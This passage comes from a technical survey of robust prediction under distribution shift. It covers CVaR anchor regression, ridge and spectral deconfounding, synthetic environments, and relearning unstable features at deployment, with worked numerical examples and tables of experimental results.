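where μ_e(b) and σ_e²(b) are the mean and variance of the residual in environment e. To construct the robustness set, one reweights the training environments in every way that multiplies no weight by more than 1/α. Each reweighting gives an anchor regression ellipsoid, and the robustness set is the union of these ellipsoids. When α is small enough, it is the smallest convex region that contains all the training shifts and their opposites, scaled by √γ.

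Londschien illustrates this with two features, X₁ and X₂. They have no effect on Y but are correlated with it through hidden confounders:

- X₁ = δ₁ + H₁ + noise
- X₂ = δ₂ + H₂ + noise
- Y = H₁ + H₂ + noise

The confounders and the noise in the features have variance 1. In 90% of the training data, the shift (δ₁, δ₂) is (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and the noise in Y has variance 2. In the remaining 10%, the shift is (0, 3) or (0, −3), and the noise in Y has variance 1.

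The mean square of the shift is 0.9 × 1² = 0.9 in X₁ and 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 in X₂, so the anchor regression set is a disc with squared radius 0.9γ. The disc includes the rare shift of 3 in X₂ only if 0.9γ ≥ 9, which means γ ≥ 10. It then also includes shifts of 3 in X₁, although X₁ never shifted by more than 1 in training.

With α = 0.1, a reweighting may multiply the weight of the rare environments by ten, which puts all the weight on them. The mean square of the shift in X₂ is then 9, so γ = 1 is enough. The union of all the ellipsoids is a diamond that reaches 1 along X₁ and 3 along X₂. Its area is 6, compared with about 28 for the disc. These sets lead to the following predictors:

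| Method | Coefficient of X₁ | Coefficient of X₂ | Error, common environments | Error, rare environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| GroupDRO | 0.34 | 0.35 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, γ = 1, α = 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

CVaR anchor regression is more accurate than anchor regression in both kinds of environment. It reduces the coefficient of X₂, the feature with the large rare shifts, but still uses X₁.

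GroupDRO gives almost the same predictor as OLS here. The common environments have more noise in Y, which no predictor can remove, so their total error is already high. GroupDRO lowers the larger of the two errors until they are equal, and protecting further against the shift in X₂ would not reduce the larger error. GroupDRO achieves the lowest worst-case total error on the training environments, so it is the right choice for someone who uses that measure. But its largest regret is about 0.80, compared with 0.28 for CVaR anchor regression.

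DRIG and CVaR anchor regression also treat differences in noise in opposite ways. Suppose blood-pressure readings vary more in one hospital because its equipment is older. DRIG amplifies this extra variance, which protects against hospitals with even worse equipment. CVaR anchor regression averages the residual variance over hospitals and applies its extra penalty only to differences in mean. DRIG suits a developer who expects the differences in noise to grow, while CVaR anchor regression suits one mainly concerned about large shifts in the mean. CVaR anchor regression's guarantee assumes average noise at deployment, so the error in an unusually noisy hospital can exceed the bound.

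### When the tail average adds nothing

If shifts follow an elliptical distribution, such as the multivariate normal, CVaR anchor regression offers no advantage over ordinary anchor regression. The squared shift then has the same distribution in every direction, apart from its scale, so the average of its largest 10% is the same multiple of its overall average in every direction. For normal shifts, this multiple is about 4.4, so CVaR anchor regression with γ = 1 and α = 0.1 gives the same predictor as ordinary anchor regression with γ ≈ 4.4.

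With unlimited data, the two would be identical. With a finite sample, CVaR relies more on the environments in the tail, which makes the estimated coefficients more variable. In Londschien's calculation for normal shifts, the added variability was small for α of at least 0.1, provided γ decreased to keep the overall penalty constant. The same equivalence holds for any distribution if all shifts lie along one line. In the running example, only X shifts, so changing α can never achieve more than changing γ.

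A small environment, such as a hospital with few patients, tends to look more shifted than it is, because its estimated mean residual contains random error and the estimate is then squared. If the residual variance is 10 and there are 50 patients, the error adds 0.2 to the square on average. CVaR may then select hospitals because they are small. Subtracting the expected excess corrects the bias, but the resulting objective can have several local minima, which makes it harder to minimize.

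### New York taxi fares

Londschien tested the method on New York taxi trips, using the pickup zone as the anchor. The models predicted the logarithm of the total charge from features such as distance, duration, time of day and payment type. The training data contained about 6 million trips from 261 zones in July 2019. The test data contained 202,790 trips from 235 zones in April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

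Lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst 10% of zones and left the average error over all zones about the same. This held for linear models, boosted decision trees and neural networks, although the robustness theorem covers only the linear case. The shift between the two months was real and was not used in training.

However, the comparison matched settings by their average error in April 2020, which a developer working in July 2019 could not have known. It shows that some combinations of α and γ gave a better trade-off than ordinary anchor regression, but not that a developer could have found them in advance. The method adds a second parameter to choose, and the choice matters most when large shifts are rare and the training data therefore contain few examples of them.

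## Penalties against hidden confounding with a single environment

Anchor regression and the methods derived from it need a record of what made the training data differ, such as a hospital identifier. This record is often missing, because all the data come from one hospital or because someone removed the identifiers. The analyst then must decide how far to move away from OLS without having seen any relationship between the variables change.

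Suppose A in the running example is normal with variance 1, instead of ±1, and that nobody recorded it. X and Y are then jointly normal, with variances 3 and 12 and covariance 5. Each equation for Y in the table produces this distribution. The last two columns give the errors of two predictors after a shift of 5 in X.

| Equation for Y | Variance of V | Causal slope | Error of slope 5/3 (OLS) | Error of slope 1 |
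|---|---|---|---|---|
| X + 2H + V | 1 | 1 | 14.33 | 5.00 |
| 5X/3 + V | 11/3 | 1.67 | 3.67 | 15.67 |
| 2X − H + V | 3 | 2 | 6.33 | 29.00 |

An analyst who chose a slope of 1 for safety would do well in the first system and badly in the other two, and could not tell from any amount of data on X and Y which system produced them. Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, make the same point about linear models with many features, where a confounded model and an unconfounded one can imply the same distribution. Protecting against confounding with a single distribution therefore requires an extra assumption.

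### Ridge regression and measurement error

Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the least-squares objective. Analysts mostly use it against overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in a small sample. But Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that it also minimises a worst-case error. Suppose that at deployment each recorded feature contains a measurement error ξ_k with mean zero, independent of the other errors, the features and the target. The mean squared error is then

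E[(Y − b·X)²] + Σ E[ξ_k²]b_k².

If each measurement error has variance at most λ, the largest possible expected squared error is E[(Y − b·X)²] + λΣb_k², which is the ridge objective.

In the running example, the ridge slope is 5/(3 + λ). With λ = 2, the slope is 1 and the worst-case error is 7, compared with 9.22 for OLS, when measurement errors have variance up to 2.

That slope equals the causal slope only by coincidence. A measurement error changes the recorded X but not Y, so it adds b²E[ξ²] to the prediction error, which is smallest at b = 0. A shift t in X itself also moves Y, so it adds (1 − b)²t², which is smallest at b = 1. With λ = 12, the ridge slope falls to 1/3, and its prediction error after a shift of 5 is 19.67, higher than that of OLS. In the third system in the table, every positive ridge penalty moves the slope away from the causal slope of 2.

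### Treating confounding like overfitting

Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization* (not Kania and Wit's paper of the same title), gives conditions under which ridge regression helps against confounding. In a small sample, the noise in Y happens to correlate with the features, so OLS attributes some of the noise to them. A hidden confounder has a similar effect, but collecting more data does not remove it. In Janzing's model, the features and the disturbance to Y are random mixtures of the same hidden sources. The coefficient error from confounding then has the same distribution as the error from overfitting, with the number of hidden sources in place of the number of observations.

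The crucial assumption is that confounding has no preferred direction: the hidden sources' effects on Y are equally likely to point any way, whatever their effects on the features. If the features are uncorrelated, the confounding error in the coefficient of a feature with variance v then has a variance of σ_c²/v, where σ_c² measures the strength of the sources' effects on Y. If the causal coefficients themselves have mean zero and variance σ_a², the best estimate multiplies each OLS coefficient by

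v/(v + σ_c²/σ_a²).

This is ridge regression with λ = σ_c²/σ_a², so the penalty should increase with the strength of confounding relative to the causal effects.

Cross-validation, the usual way to set λ, does not work here because the held-out data contain the same confounding as the rest of the training data. Janzing instead estimates a confounding strength between 0 and 1, which is roughly the share of the squared length of the OLS coefficient vector that is due to confounding. Confounding errors are largest in directions where the features vary little, so an OLS vector concentrated in those directions suggests strong confounding. The algorithm then increases the ridge or lasso penalty until the squared length of the vector has fallen by the estimated share.

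For example, suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 1 and OLS coefficients 1 and 2. The OLS vector has a squared length of 5, so if the estimated confounding strength is 0.5, the ridge vector should have a squared length of 2.5. Its coefficients are 4/(4 + λ) and 2/(1 + λ), so λ ≈ 0.53 and the coefficients are about 0.88 and 1.31. The second coefficient falls by a larger proportion because its feature varies less.

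In practice, two features are too few to estimate the strength of confounding, since the larger coefficient might be a real effect. The estimate also depends on the units. Rescaling both features to variance 1 would leave no low-variance direction to examine. Janzing acknowledges this problem but sees no obvious alternative to rescaling when features have different units.

He tested the method on simulated data with 30 features and 1,000 observations. He counted a success when the estimated coefficients were clearly closer to the causal ones than both the OLS coefficients and a vector of zeros. The ridge version succeeded in 69% of cases and did clearly worse than at least one of these baselines in 8%. Cross-validated ridge regression succeeded in 8% and did clearly worse in 56%. He drew the confounding effects at random in all directions, as the method assumes.

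The tests on real data were less conclusive. In one, a webcam image on a laptop screen determined most of the light reaching a sensor, and random voltages to two LEDs acted as the confounder. The method clearly improved the coefficients in three of 12 datasets and made none worse. In another, Janzing predicted the taste of red wine from its ingredients and left out alcohol to create confounding. The relative error fell from about 0.8 to 0.45 with ridge and 0.35 with lasso. Setting every coefficient to zero gives 0.5 on this measure, so ridge was only slightly better than that.

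### Penalties that are too strong or too weak

Janzing conjectured that estimating causal effects generally requires a stronger penalty than prediction does. Vankadara and colleagues worked out when this is true for ridge regression with many features. They measured the error after an intervention that leaves the distribution of the features unchanged but breaks their link with the confounder. In the running example, this error is 5 + 3(1 − b)², which is 6.33 for OLS.

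The answer depends on a measure of confounding strength, ζ. If β̃ is the vector of OLS coefficients with unlimited data and β is the causal vector, then

ζ = (β̃ − β)·β̃ / ‖β̃‖².

| ζ | Best ridge penalty for causal effects |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Smaller than the best one for prediction, possibly zero or negative |
| 0 | The same |
| Between 0 and 1 | Larger, and increasing with ζ |
| 1 or more | Infinite, so that every coefficient is zero |

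A drug that lowers mortality illustrates the extreme cases. If doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, OLS may underestimate the drug's benefit, in which case ζ is negative and shrinking the coefficient makes the underestimate worse. If the confounding is so strong that higher doses go with more deaths, ζ is above 1 and the OLS coefficient has the wrong sign. Ignoring the dose is then better than using any fraction of that coefficient.

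When there are far more observations than features, the best penalty for prediction approaches zero. For features with variance 1, the best causal penalty approaches ζ/(1 − ζ) if ζ is between 0 and 1. In the running example ζ is 0.4, so the penalty is 0.67, or 2 after adjusting for the variance of X. A ridge penalty of 2 gave the slope of 1 above. For the third system in the first table, ζ is −0.2, and the penalty that would recover the causal slope is −0.5.

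Vankadara and colleagues consider values of ζ between 0 and 1 the most relevant in practice. If the causal and confounding effects arise independently and there are many features, their vectors are nearly perpendicular, so ζ falls in this range and Janzing's conjecture holds. This independence is much harder to defend when there are only a few features or when doctors choose treatments for their effects.

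Vankadara and colleagues suggest estimating ζ with Janzing's procedure. But their theorems, which give the right penalty when ζ is already known, assume that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. In that case the direction of the OLS vector contains no information about confounding, so the procedure could not estimate ζ.

### Confounders that affect many features

Spectral deconfounding shrinks the directions in which features vary most, whereas a ridge penalty has its largest proportional effect on the directions in which they vary least. *Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models* (Ćevid, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2018) assumes that only a few features affect the target directly, while each hidden confounder affects many features.

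To see why this helps, suppose there are p features X_j = H + U_j and only the first affects the target, so that Y = X₁ + 2H + V. H, V and all the U_j are independent with variance 1. With unlimited data, confounding adds 2/(p + 1) to every OLS coefficient, which is 1 for a single feature and 0.02 for 99. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (Bühlmann and Ćevid, 2020) calls this a "blessing of dimensionality", since the length of the bias vector shrinks in proportion to 1/√p.

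The small biases still add up, because all the features rise and fall with H. With 99 features, they add 1.98H to the OLS prediction, almost the full 2H in the equation for Y. This contribution lies along the direction of the features' average, where the variance is 100, compared with 1 in every perpendicular direction.

The method has three steps:

1. Compute the singular values of the feature data, which measure how much the features vary in each direction.
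2. Reduce every singular value above the median to the median, and apply the same linear transformation to the target. This is called the Trim transform.
3. Fit a lasso to the transformed data.

In the example, the second step reduces the spread in the leading direction from 10 to 1. X₁ varies mostly in other directions, so its contribution remains. The many small coefficients now explain little of the target, and the lasso can drop them. The penalty in the third step is essential because ordinary least squares would undo the transformation when there are fewer features than observations. *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for nonlinear models, where deconfounding requires combining the transformation with regularisation, especially early stopping. It followed *Spectrally Deconfounded Random Forests* (2025), which reported similar performance to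 ordinary forests when there was no confounding.

An older approach entirely removes the first few principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation. It requires a good guess of the number of confounders, and in simulations by Ćevid and colleagues its errors grew when the guess was wrong. The Trim transform does not need this number. Ćevid and colleagues prove that its coefficient error shrinks at the same rate as that of a lasso without confounding when there are at least as many features as observations, each confounder affects many features, and some technical conditions hold. If the number of features is fixed, some error remains however many observations there are.

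The method fails when a confounder H affects only one feature, as in the original running example. The other features then contain no information about H, so the bias in the affected feature's coefficient remains.

Ćevid and colleagues tested the method on the activity of 14,713 genes in 491 samples of muscle tissue, along with 65 variables that serve as proxies for hidden confounders. They selected genes that help predict another gene's activity, removed the influence of some of the proxies, and selected again. Averaged over 500 target genes, the selection changed less with the Trim transform than with the lasso. This is evidence of more stable selection, but the test did not measure prediction error after a shift, and nobody knows which of the selected genes are causes.

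They conclude that there is "essentially nothing to lose" from using the method. This claim is about estimating coefficients and does not apply to prediction. The next table compares OLS with the causal predictor, the target of spectral deconfounding, in the example with 99 features.

| Change at deployment | Error of OLS | Error of causal predictor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 5 |
| Mean of H rises by 2 | 1.04 | 21 |
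| One feature other than X₁ rises by 2 | 1.04 | 5 |
| All features rise by 2, H unchanged | 16.72 | 5 |
| Effect of H on all features changes from 1 to −1 | 16.88 | 5 |

With this many features, OLS effectively measures H, so its predictions can adjust when H changes and are barely affected by a change in one feature. The causal predictor has much higher error and is preferable only if the relation between H and many features may change at once, such as when a hospital replaces all its laboratory equipment. In this example, a shift common to all the features must exceed about 1 before the causal predictor does better.

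### Environments made by reweighting

Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, create artificial environments from a single dataset. They assume that Y = g₀(X) + ε, where g₀ is the causal predictor and the noise ε is independent of g₀(X). The mean squared error of g₀ is then the same for low predictions as for high ones, so reweighting the data to make some predicted values more common does not change it.

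Their penalty measures how far a candidate predictor departs from this condition. For each threshold, it takes the mean squared error of the observations whose predictions lie below the threshold, subtracts the overall mean squared error, and multiplies the difference by those observations' share of the data. The penalty is the average of the squared results, using each prediction as a threshold. The method minimises the mean squared error plus λ times this penalty.

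Suppose a model has a mean squared error of 2 on the half of the data with the lowest predictions and 6 on the other half. Its overall error is 4 and its penalty is 1/3. A second model has an error of 5 at every prediction level, so its penalty is zero. The method selects the second model once λ exceeds 3.

At any positive λ, the objective equals a worst-case error over reweightings of this kind, minus a penalty for large reweightings. If some reweightings use negative weights, the objective is an upper bound on the worst case over real distributions. This guarantee covers changes in how common different patients are, but not changes in the relation between an unstable feature and the target.

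The method protects against that kind of change only if it finds g₀ as λ increases. Yang and colleagues prove that it does under a further condition, orthogonality, which requires that no predictor with constant error across its predictions has predictions that correlate with ε. One cannot tell from a single distribution whether orthogonality holds, and the condition fails when all variables are jointly normal and OLS differs from g₀. The errors of OLS are then independent of the features, so its penalty is zero and the method returns OLS for every λ. The method would give a slope of 5/3 in all three systems in the first table.

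The first assumption also excludes the confounding in the running example, where the noise 2H + V correlates with the causal prediction X. The method does allow hidden confounders that affect only the target and non-causal features, and it is designed for cases where the features include an effect of the target.

Yang and colleagues simulated such a case with deliberately non-normal noise. One feature caused Y and the other was an effect of Y. They changed the relation between Y and its effect in three ways. OLS had an error of 2.86 without a shift and between 8.93 and 13.86 with one, while their method stayed at about 4.0 throughout. With a neural network and a nonlinear relation, the best setting still had an error of 2.30 under the worst of the three shifts, compared with about 1 for the causal predictor.

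The evaluation also used single-cell measurements of gene activity. The models predicted the activity of one gene from that of nine others. The training data contained unmodified cells and, in some runs, cells from experiments that each suppressed one of these ten genes. The test data came from 50 experiments that suppressed other genes. The table gives the largest error over these 50 environments, averaged over 20 random draws of the training data.

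| Experiments in training | OLS | Anchor regression | DRIG | Synthetic environments | DRIG and synthetic environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

Without any recorded environments, the method reduced the largest error by a third. DRIG, which relies on differences between recorded environments, outperformed it once the training data included five experiments. The comparison with OLS favors the other methods, because the researchers chose the 50 test environments in which OLS trained on unmodified cells had the largest errors. They also chose each method's settings by its error on the test data.

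### Choosing a penalty without a second environment

That choice of settings is a serious limitation, since a developer with one environment has no test data from another. With no experiments in training, the best λ was always the largest value Yang and colleagues tried, and they leave open how to choose it from the data. Cross-validation tends to choose too weak a penalty because the confounded relation predicts better on held-out data. Ćevid and colleagues suggest raising the cross-validated penalty slightly, but the correct increase depends on the unknown strength of confounding.

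Yang and colleagues also offer a statistical test of whether a predictor has the same error at every prediction level. A rejection shows that the predictor cannot be g₀ if their model holds. A pass is much less informative, because OLS would satisfy the condition exactly in the jointly normal systems, including the first, where a shift of 5 raises its error to 14.33.

Data from one additional environment could distinguish between the systems that the test cannot tell apart. If a second hospital differed only in the mechanism that produces X, and its mean of X were 5 higher, its mean of Y would be 5, 8.33 or 10 higher, depending on which system produced the data.

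## The case for relearning unstable features at deployment

The methods in the last three sections fix one predictor before deployment. If an unstable relation can reverse, no fixed predictor can benefit from it in every environment. In the earlier example where Y causes Z with coefficient c, the stable predictor has an error of 1. Any fixed predictor with a lower error at c = 3 must have an error above 1 at c = −3, because the correlation between Y and Z changes sign.

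Z is equally informative in both environments, and only the direction of the relation differs. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* therefore proposes relearning such relations in each new environment instead of deciding in advance how much to rely on them. A hospital with enough labelled patients could refit the model, but it often learns their outcomes late. Eastwood and colleagues show how to relearn the relation from unlabelled cases.

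### Labels from the stable predictor

Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, has five steps when there are two classes:

1. Use several training environments to learn a stable predictor and a separate set of unstable features. The training objective rewards the accuracy of the stable predictor, both alone and combined with the unstable features. It also penalises instability in the stable part and any dependence between the two sets of features within a class.
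2. At deployment, label each new case with the stable predictor.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts these labels from the unstable features alone.
4. Correct its output for the error rate of the labels.
5. Combine the corrected output with the stable prediction.

For the fourth step, let ε₁ be the share of class-1 cases that receive label 1, and ε₀ the share of class-0 cases that receive label 0. Suppose a given value of the unstable feature has a true probability p of belonging to class 1. The share of cases with that value that receive label 1 is then

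q = ε₁p + (1 − ε₀)(1 − p), so p = (q + ε₀ − 1)/(ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

The fifth step multiplies the odds from the stable features by the odds from the unstable ones, then divides by the overall odds of class 1. Both predictions already include the overall frequency of the class, so without the division it would be counted twice.

In the coloured-digit example, classes and colours are equally common. Labelling by shape is right 75% of the time in each class and gives label 1 to 70% of red digits. After correcting for the errors in these labels, the probability that a red digit belongs to class 1 is (0.70 − 0.25)/0.50 = 0.90. If its shape also suggests class 1, with a probability of 0.75, the combined odds are 3 × 9 = 27 to 1, a probability of about 0.96.

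The correction changes decisions as well as probabilities. Green digits receive label 1 in 30% of cases, and the correction lowers this to 10%. If a green digit's shape suggests class 1, the combined odds of class 1 are then 3 × 1/9, or 1 to 3, so the classifier follows colour. Without the correction, the odds are 3 × 3/7, or 9 to 7, and it follows shape. The uncorrected classifier therefore always agrees with shape and stays at 75% accuracy, while the corrected one reaches 90%, even though a quarter of the labels it learned from were wrong.

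A developer can estimate ε₀ and ε₁ without any true labels if the stable predictor is calibrated, meaning that cases to which it gives a probability of 75% belong to class 1 75% of the time. If it were overconfident and implied that its labels were 90% accurate, the corrected probability for red digits would be (0.70 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.75, which is too low. (The published algorithm uses the stable probabilities themselves as labels instead of rounding them to 0 or 1. This changes q and the error rates, but the corrected probability in the example is still 0.90.)

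Training the combined predictor directly on the stable part's labels, while adjusting only the unstable part, fails because the stable part already reproduces those labels and colour cannot improve the fit. This is also true when the labels are drawn at random from the stable probabilities. Among digits whose shape gives a probability of 0.75, 75% then receive label 1, whether they are red or green. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the usual classification loss is smallest when the unstable part contributes nothing. A classifier that receives only colour avoids this problem, because colour still predicts the labels through its relation to the true class.

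The same procedure works for features that were missing from the training data. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that a stable predictor of diabetes based on age and genetics could label patients at a clinic that also measures glucose, and that the clinic could use those labels to learn how to predict diabetes from glucose.

### How the labels can mislead

With enough unlabelled data, the combined classifier is guaranteed to approach the best possible one for the new environment if the stable relation holds there, the stable features are informative about the class, and the stable and unstable features are independent within each class.

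In theory, any accuracy above chance is enough, but weak labels require far more data. With 2,500 red digits, the share that receives label 1 has a standard error of about 0.01. The correction divides this error by ε₀ + ε₁ − 1, so it grows to 0.02 if the labels are right 75% of the time and to 0.5 if they are right 51% of the time.

Independence within classes is harder to check. Suppose colour has no relation to the class in the new environment, but the stable classifier is more likely to assign label 1 to red digits:

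| Share that receives label 1 | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Class-1 digits | 95% | 55% |
| Class-0 digits | 45% | 5% |
| All digits | 70% | 30% |

The labels are still right 75% of the time in each class, and the unlabelled data look the same as before. The correction again gives red digits a probability of 0.90, although the true value is 0.50. The combined classifier follows colour, so its accuracy falls from 75% to 50%. In a hospital, this could happen if an old scanner produced shadows that the stable model often mistook for disease. The method would then treat the scanner as strong evidence of disease.

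Eastwood and colleagues argue informally that the correction usually helps even when independence fails. But they compare the unstable classifier with and without the correction, which does not show that using the corrected classifier is better than relying on the stable predictor alone, and in the example above it is much worse.

A change in how common the classes are can also make the stable relation unstable. If shape indicates the correct class 75% of the time within each class, and class 1 falls from 50% to 20% of cases, the probability of class 1 given a shape that suggests it falls from 0.75 to 0.43. The stable predictor is then no longer calibrated, so the label error rates estimated from it are wrong.

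### Experiments with relearned features

In the main experiment on coloured digits, Eastwood and colleagues varied how often colour matched the label at deployment. They also tested ordinary training and IRM with a simpler form of adaptation, in which a model updates all its layers using its own predictions as labels. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Colour matches label | Ordinary | Ordinary, own labels | IRM | IRM, own labels | Stable Feature Boosting |
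|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.5 | 100.0 | 70.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| 90% | 88.5 | 90.0 | 70.3 | 89.4 | 90.5 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 50.1 | 69.9 | 63.5 | 69.2 |
| 10% | 16.4 | 9.9 | 69.6 | 87.2 | 88.7 |
| 0% | 7.6 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 98.2 | 98.9 |

Adaptation made the ordinary model worse when colour reversed, because its labels came from colour. Most of the benefit came from starting with a stable model, since IRM adapted with its own labels did nearly as well as Stable Feature Boosting at both extremes. The two methods differed most when colour contained no information. IRM then lost 6.4 points by adapting, while Stable Feature Boosting was about as accurate as unadapted IRM.

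The researchers also tested the components separately, in the environment where colour matched the label 10% of the time. Accuracy was 70.6% before adaptation and 78.0% after adapting with uncorrected labels. The correction raised it to 83.4%, and also calibrating the stable predictor raised it to 84.9%. Using the improved predictions to relabel the data, for five rounds in total, gave 88.7%, although the theoretical guarantee does not cover repeated rounds. Adapting with true labels gave 89.0%.

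These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used labelled data from the test environment to choose the training settings for every method. They acknowledge this and consider it hard to avoid on this dataset. Accuracy after adaptation also depended heavily on the stable predictor. With a different stability penalty, accuracy was 67.0% before adaptation and only 77.0% afterwards.

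In a synthetic test where the stable and unstable inputs were not independent within each class, relearning still raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%. The researchers suggest that the method may tolerate some violations of its independence assumption. Another possible explanation is that the learned features satisfied the assumption even though the raw inputs did not. In the equations that generate the data, the unstable input records whether a noisy copy of the label differs from the stable input. A network that receives both inputs can therefore recover the noisy copy, which is independent of the stable input within each class.

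The gains on more realistic images were smaller. On the four image styles of PACS, relearning raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.9 points, from an average of 78.8% to 81.2%. Ordinary training averaged 78.0%. On tissue slides from a hospital not used in training, accuracy rose only from 89.8% to 90.3%, and ordinary training reached 90.2%. Eastwood and colleagues expect their method to help only where a stable predictor already improves on ordinary training, which it did not do on the slides. Better settings for ordinary training had a much larger effect on the slides, raising its accuracy from about 70% to 90%.

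### When the mix of patients changes

*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) relearns something simpler, the frequency of each combination of the class and a known nuisance variable, and assumes that environments differ only in these frequencies. If the class is disease and the nuisance variable is sex, X-rays of women with the disease must look the same in every hospital, but the share of patients who are women with the disease may change.

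The method trains a classifier to predict the combination, then multiplies each predicted probability by the combination's frequency at deployment divided by its frequency in training. Suppose half of the patients are women, and 20% of women in the training data have the disease. If a woman's X-ray is ambiguous, the classifier gives a probability of 0.20. At a hospital where 80% of women have the disease, the reweighted probability is 0.80. If half of all patients had the disease both in training and at deployment, a classifier that ignored sex would give 0.50 in both settings.

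Expectation maximisation estimates the new frequencies from unlabelled cases. It starts with the training frequencies, uses them to calculate each case's probabilities, averages these to get new frequencies, and repeats. The problem usually has a single best solution, but calibration is again important.

Sun and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection with 65,240 patients. They resampled the data to create 21 test distributions with different relations between sex and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The model used numerical summaries of the images, from which sex was easier to predict than the disease. As the relation moved away from the one in training, the ordinarily trained model got steadily worse, invariant methods stayed about the same, and the adapted model did better than both. It had no advantage over the invariant methods when sex and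 disease were unrelated, because sex then gave no information about the disease. Creating the shifts by resampling ensured that the test met the method's main assumption. A real hospital might also have different scanners, which would violate that assumption.

The adapted classifier is meant to maximize average accuracy in the new environment, which can harm rare groups. On a dataset of celebrity photos, its accuracy for one combination of hair colour and sex fell from 84.7% to 51.3% after adaptation. When the procedure estimates that a combination is rare, it lowers its probability for every image. A developer who cares most about the group with the lowest accuracy should therefore leave the balanced classifier unadapted, as Sun and colleagues do when they measure worst-group accuracy.

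Their method allows the frequency of the disease to change, while Stable Feature Boosting does not require anyone to identify or label the nuisance variable. Later work extends both approaches. *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) builds on Stable Feature Boosting and lets the environment affect the label as well as the image. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) extends the estimation of class frequencies to any kind of label, including numerical ones, and to shifts that also change the distribution of the features.

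### Learning from unreliable labels

Many recent methods adapt a model by using its own predictions as labels, without first separating stable from unstable features. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that these labels can be noisy and describes several ways to correct them. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that wrong labels spread errors during training when unstable correlations are strong and deployment data are scarce. Its method instead minimises the worst-case error over a set of plausible deployment distributions. This raised accuracy over ordinary training by 38.9 points on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, but by only 6.6 points on coloured digits.

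Continuous adaptation can also damage a model that worked well. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested EATA, which updates an image classifier as new images arrive, on corrupted images whose mix of classes changed over time. With aggressive updates, EATA collapsed in four of eight runs. Its average error on clean images was 67.0% after these updates, compared with 18.8% after gentler ones. Errors tended to rise as the model's labels concentrated on fewer classes. Adding a control that counteracts this concentration prevented collapse in all eight runs and reduced the error on clean images to 21.1%.

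Other methods adapt too little. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) studied streams in which images of the same class tend to arrive together, so recent images help predict the next one. Most methods were about as accurate as the unadapted model. Two methods that explicitly used class frequencies did better as this grouping became stronger, and the better one reached 71.0% accuracy when the classes arrived one after another.

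Adaptation methods have made uneven progress on unstable correlations. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports average accuracy 4.5 points higher than the next best adaptation method on coloured digits, but only 1.4 points higher on Waterbirds. Both datasets are constructed, so these results do not show how often adaptation would help in practice.

### The first cases

When a model makes its first prediction in a new environment, it has no data from that environment to relearn from. How long this lack of data matters depends on how much the developer already knows about the shift.

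In the running example, suppose the developer knows that only the mean of X can shift. The developer can then estimate the shift t by averaging X over n earlier cases, without any values of Y. Predicting Y as 2X minus this average gives an error of 3 + 2/n for any t. After one case the error is 5, the same as for the causal predictor. It falls to 3.67 after three cases, which equals the error of OLS at the size of shift seen in training, and to 3.2 after ten.

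This rapid improvement depends on the assumption about what shifted. If the mean of H rises by s instead, the average of X rises in the same way, so unlabelled values of X cannot show which change occurred. The corrected prediction then has an error of 3 + 2/n + 4s², compared with 3 + s² for predicting 2X with no correction.

Relearning takes longer when the developer knows less. In the coloured-digit example, 20 red digits would leave a standard error of about 20 percentage points on the corrected probability of 0.90. Sun and colleagues collected batches of 64 or 512 unlabelled cases before predicting any of their labels. A hospital could wait for a batch in a retrospective study, but not when a patient needs a decision immediately.

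Some methods are designed to adapt as deployment data arrive. *Invariant Subspace Decomposition* (2024) splits a linear relation into a part that stays constant over time and a part that changes. It predicts from the constant part when no recent training data exist, and adds the changing part once a small amount is available. In *Context is Environment* (2023), Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues train a model to use the unlabelled cases it has already received as context for the next one, so its predictions can adapt gradually. They report significant improvements in new environments, but the model has no context for the first case.

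The predictor used before adaptation matters more when environments are small or change often. If adaptation takes 100 cases and the environment changes every 200 cases, half of all predictions come from the unadapted model. For those predictions, the developer still has to choose between the stable predictor, OLS and a compromise such as anchor regression, without any data from the new environment.

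## How the expected size of a shift should set the penalty

A developer with no data from a new environment may still have some idea of how large its shift will be. To use anchor regression, the developer must express that idea as a number, γ. The worst-case theorem ties γ to the largest shift the developer wants to cover. People are more likely to know the typical size of a shift than a firm limit on it, and in the linear model the typical size is enough to set γ.

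### The penalty for an average shift

Let the shift v be random and independent of the noise ε. As in the proof of the worst-case theorem, w depends on the predictor's coefficients b, and the expected squared error at deployment is

E[(w·ε)²] + E[(w·v)²].

The anchor objective is

E[(w·ε)²] + γE[(w·MA)²].

The two expressions are equal for every b if E[vvᵀ] = γE[(MA)(MA)ᵀ]. This means that the mean square of the future shifts, v, is γ times that of the training shifts, MA, in every direction. The coefficients that minimise the anchor objective then also minimise the expected error at deployment.

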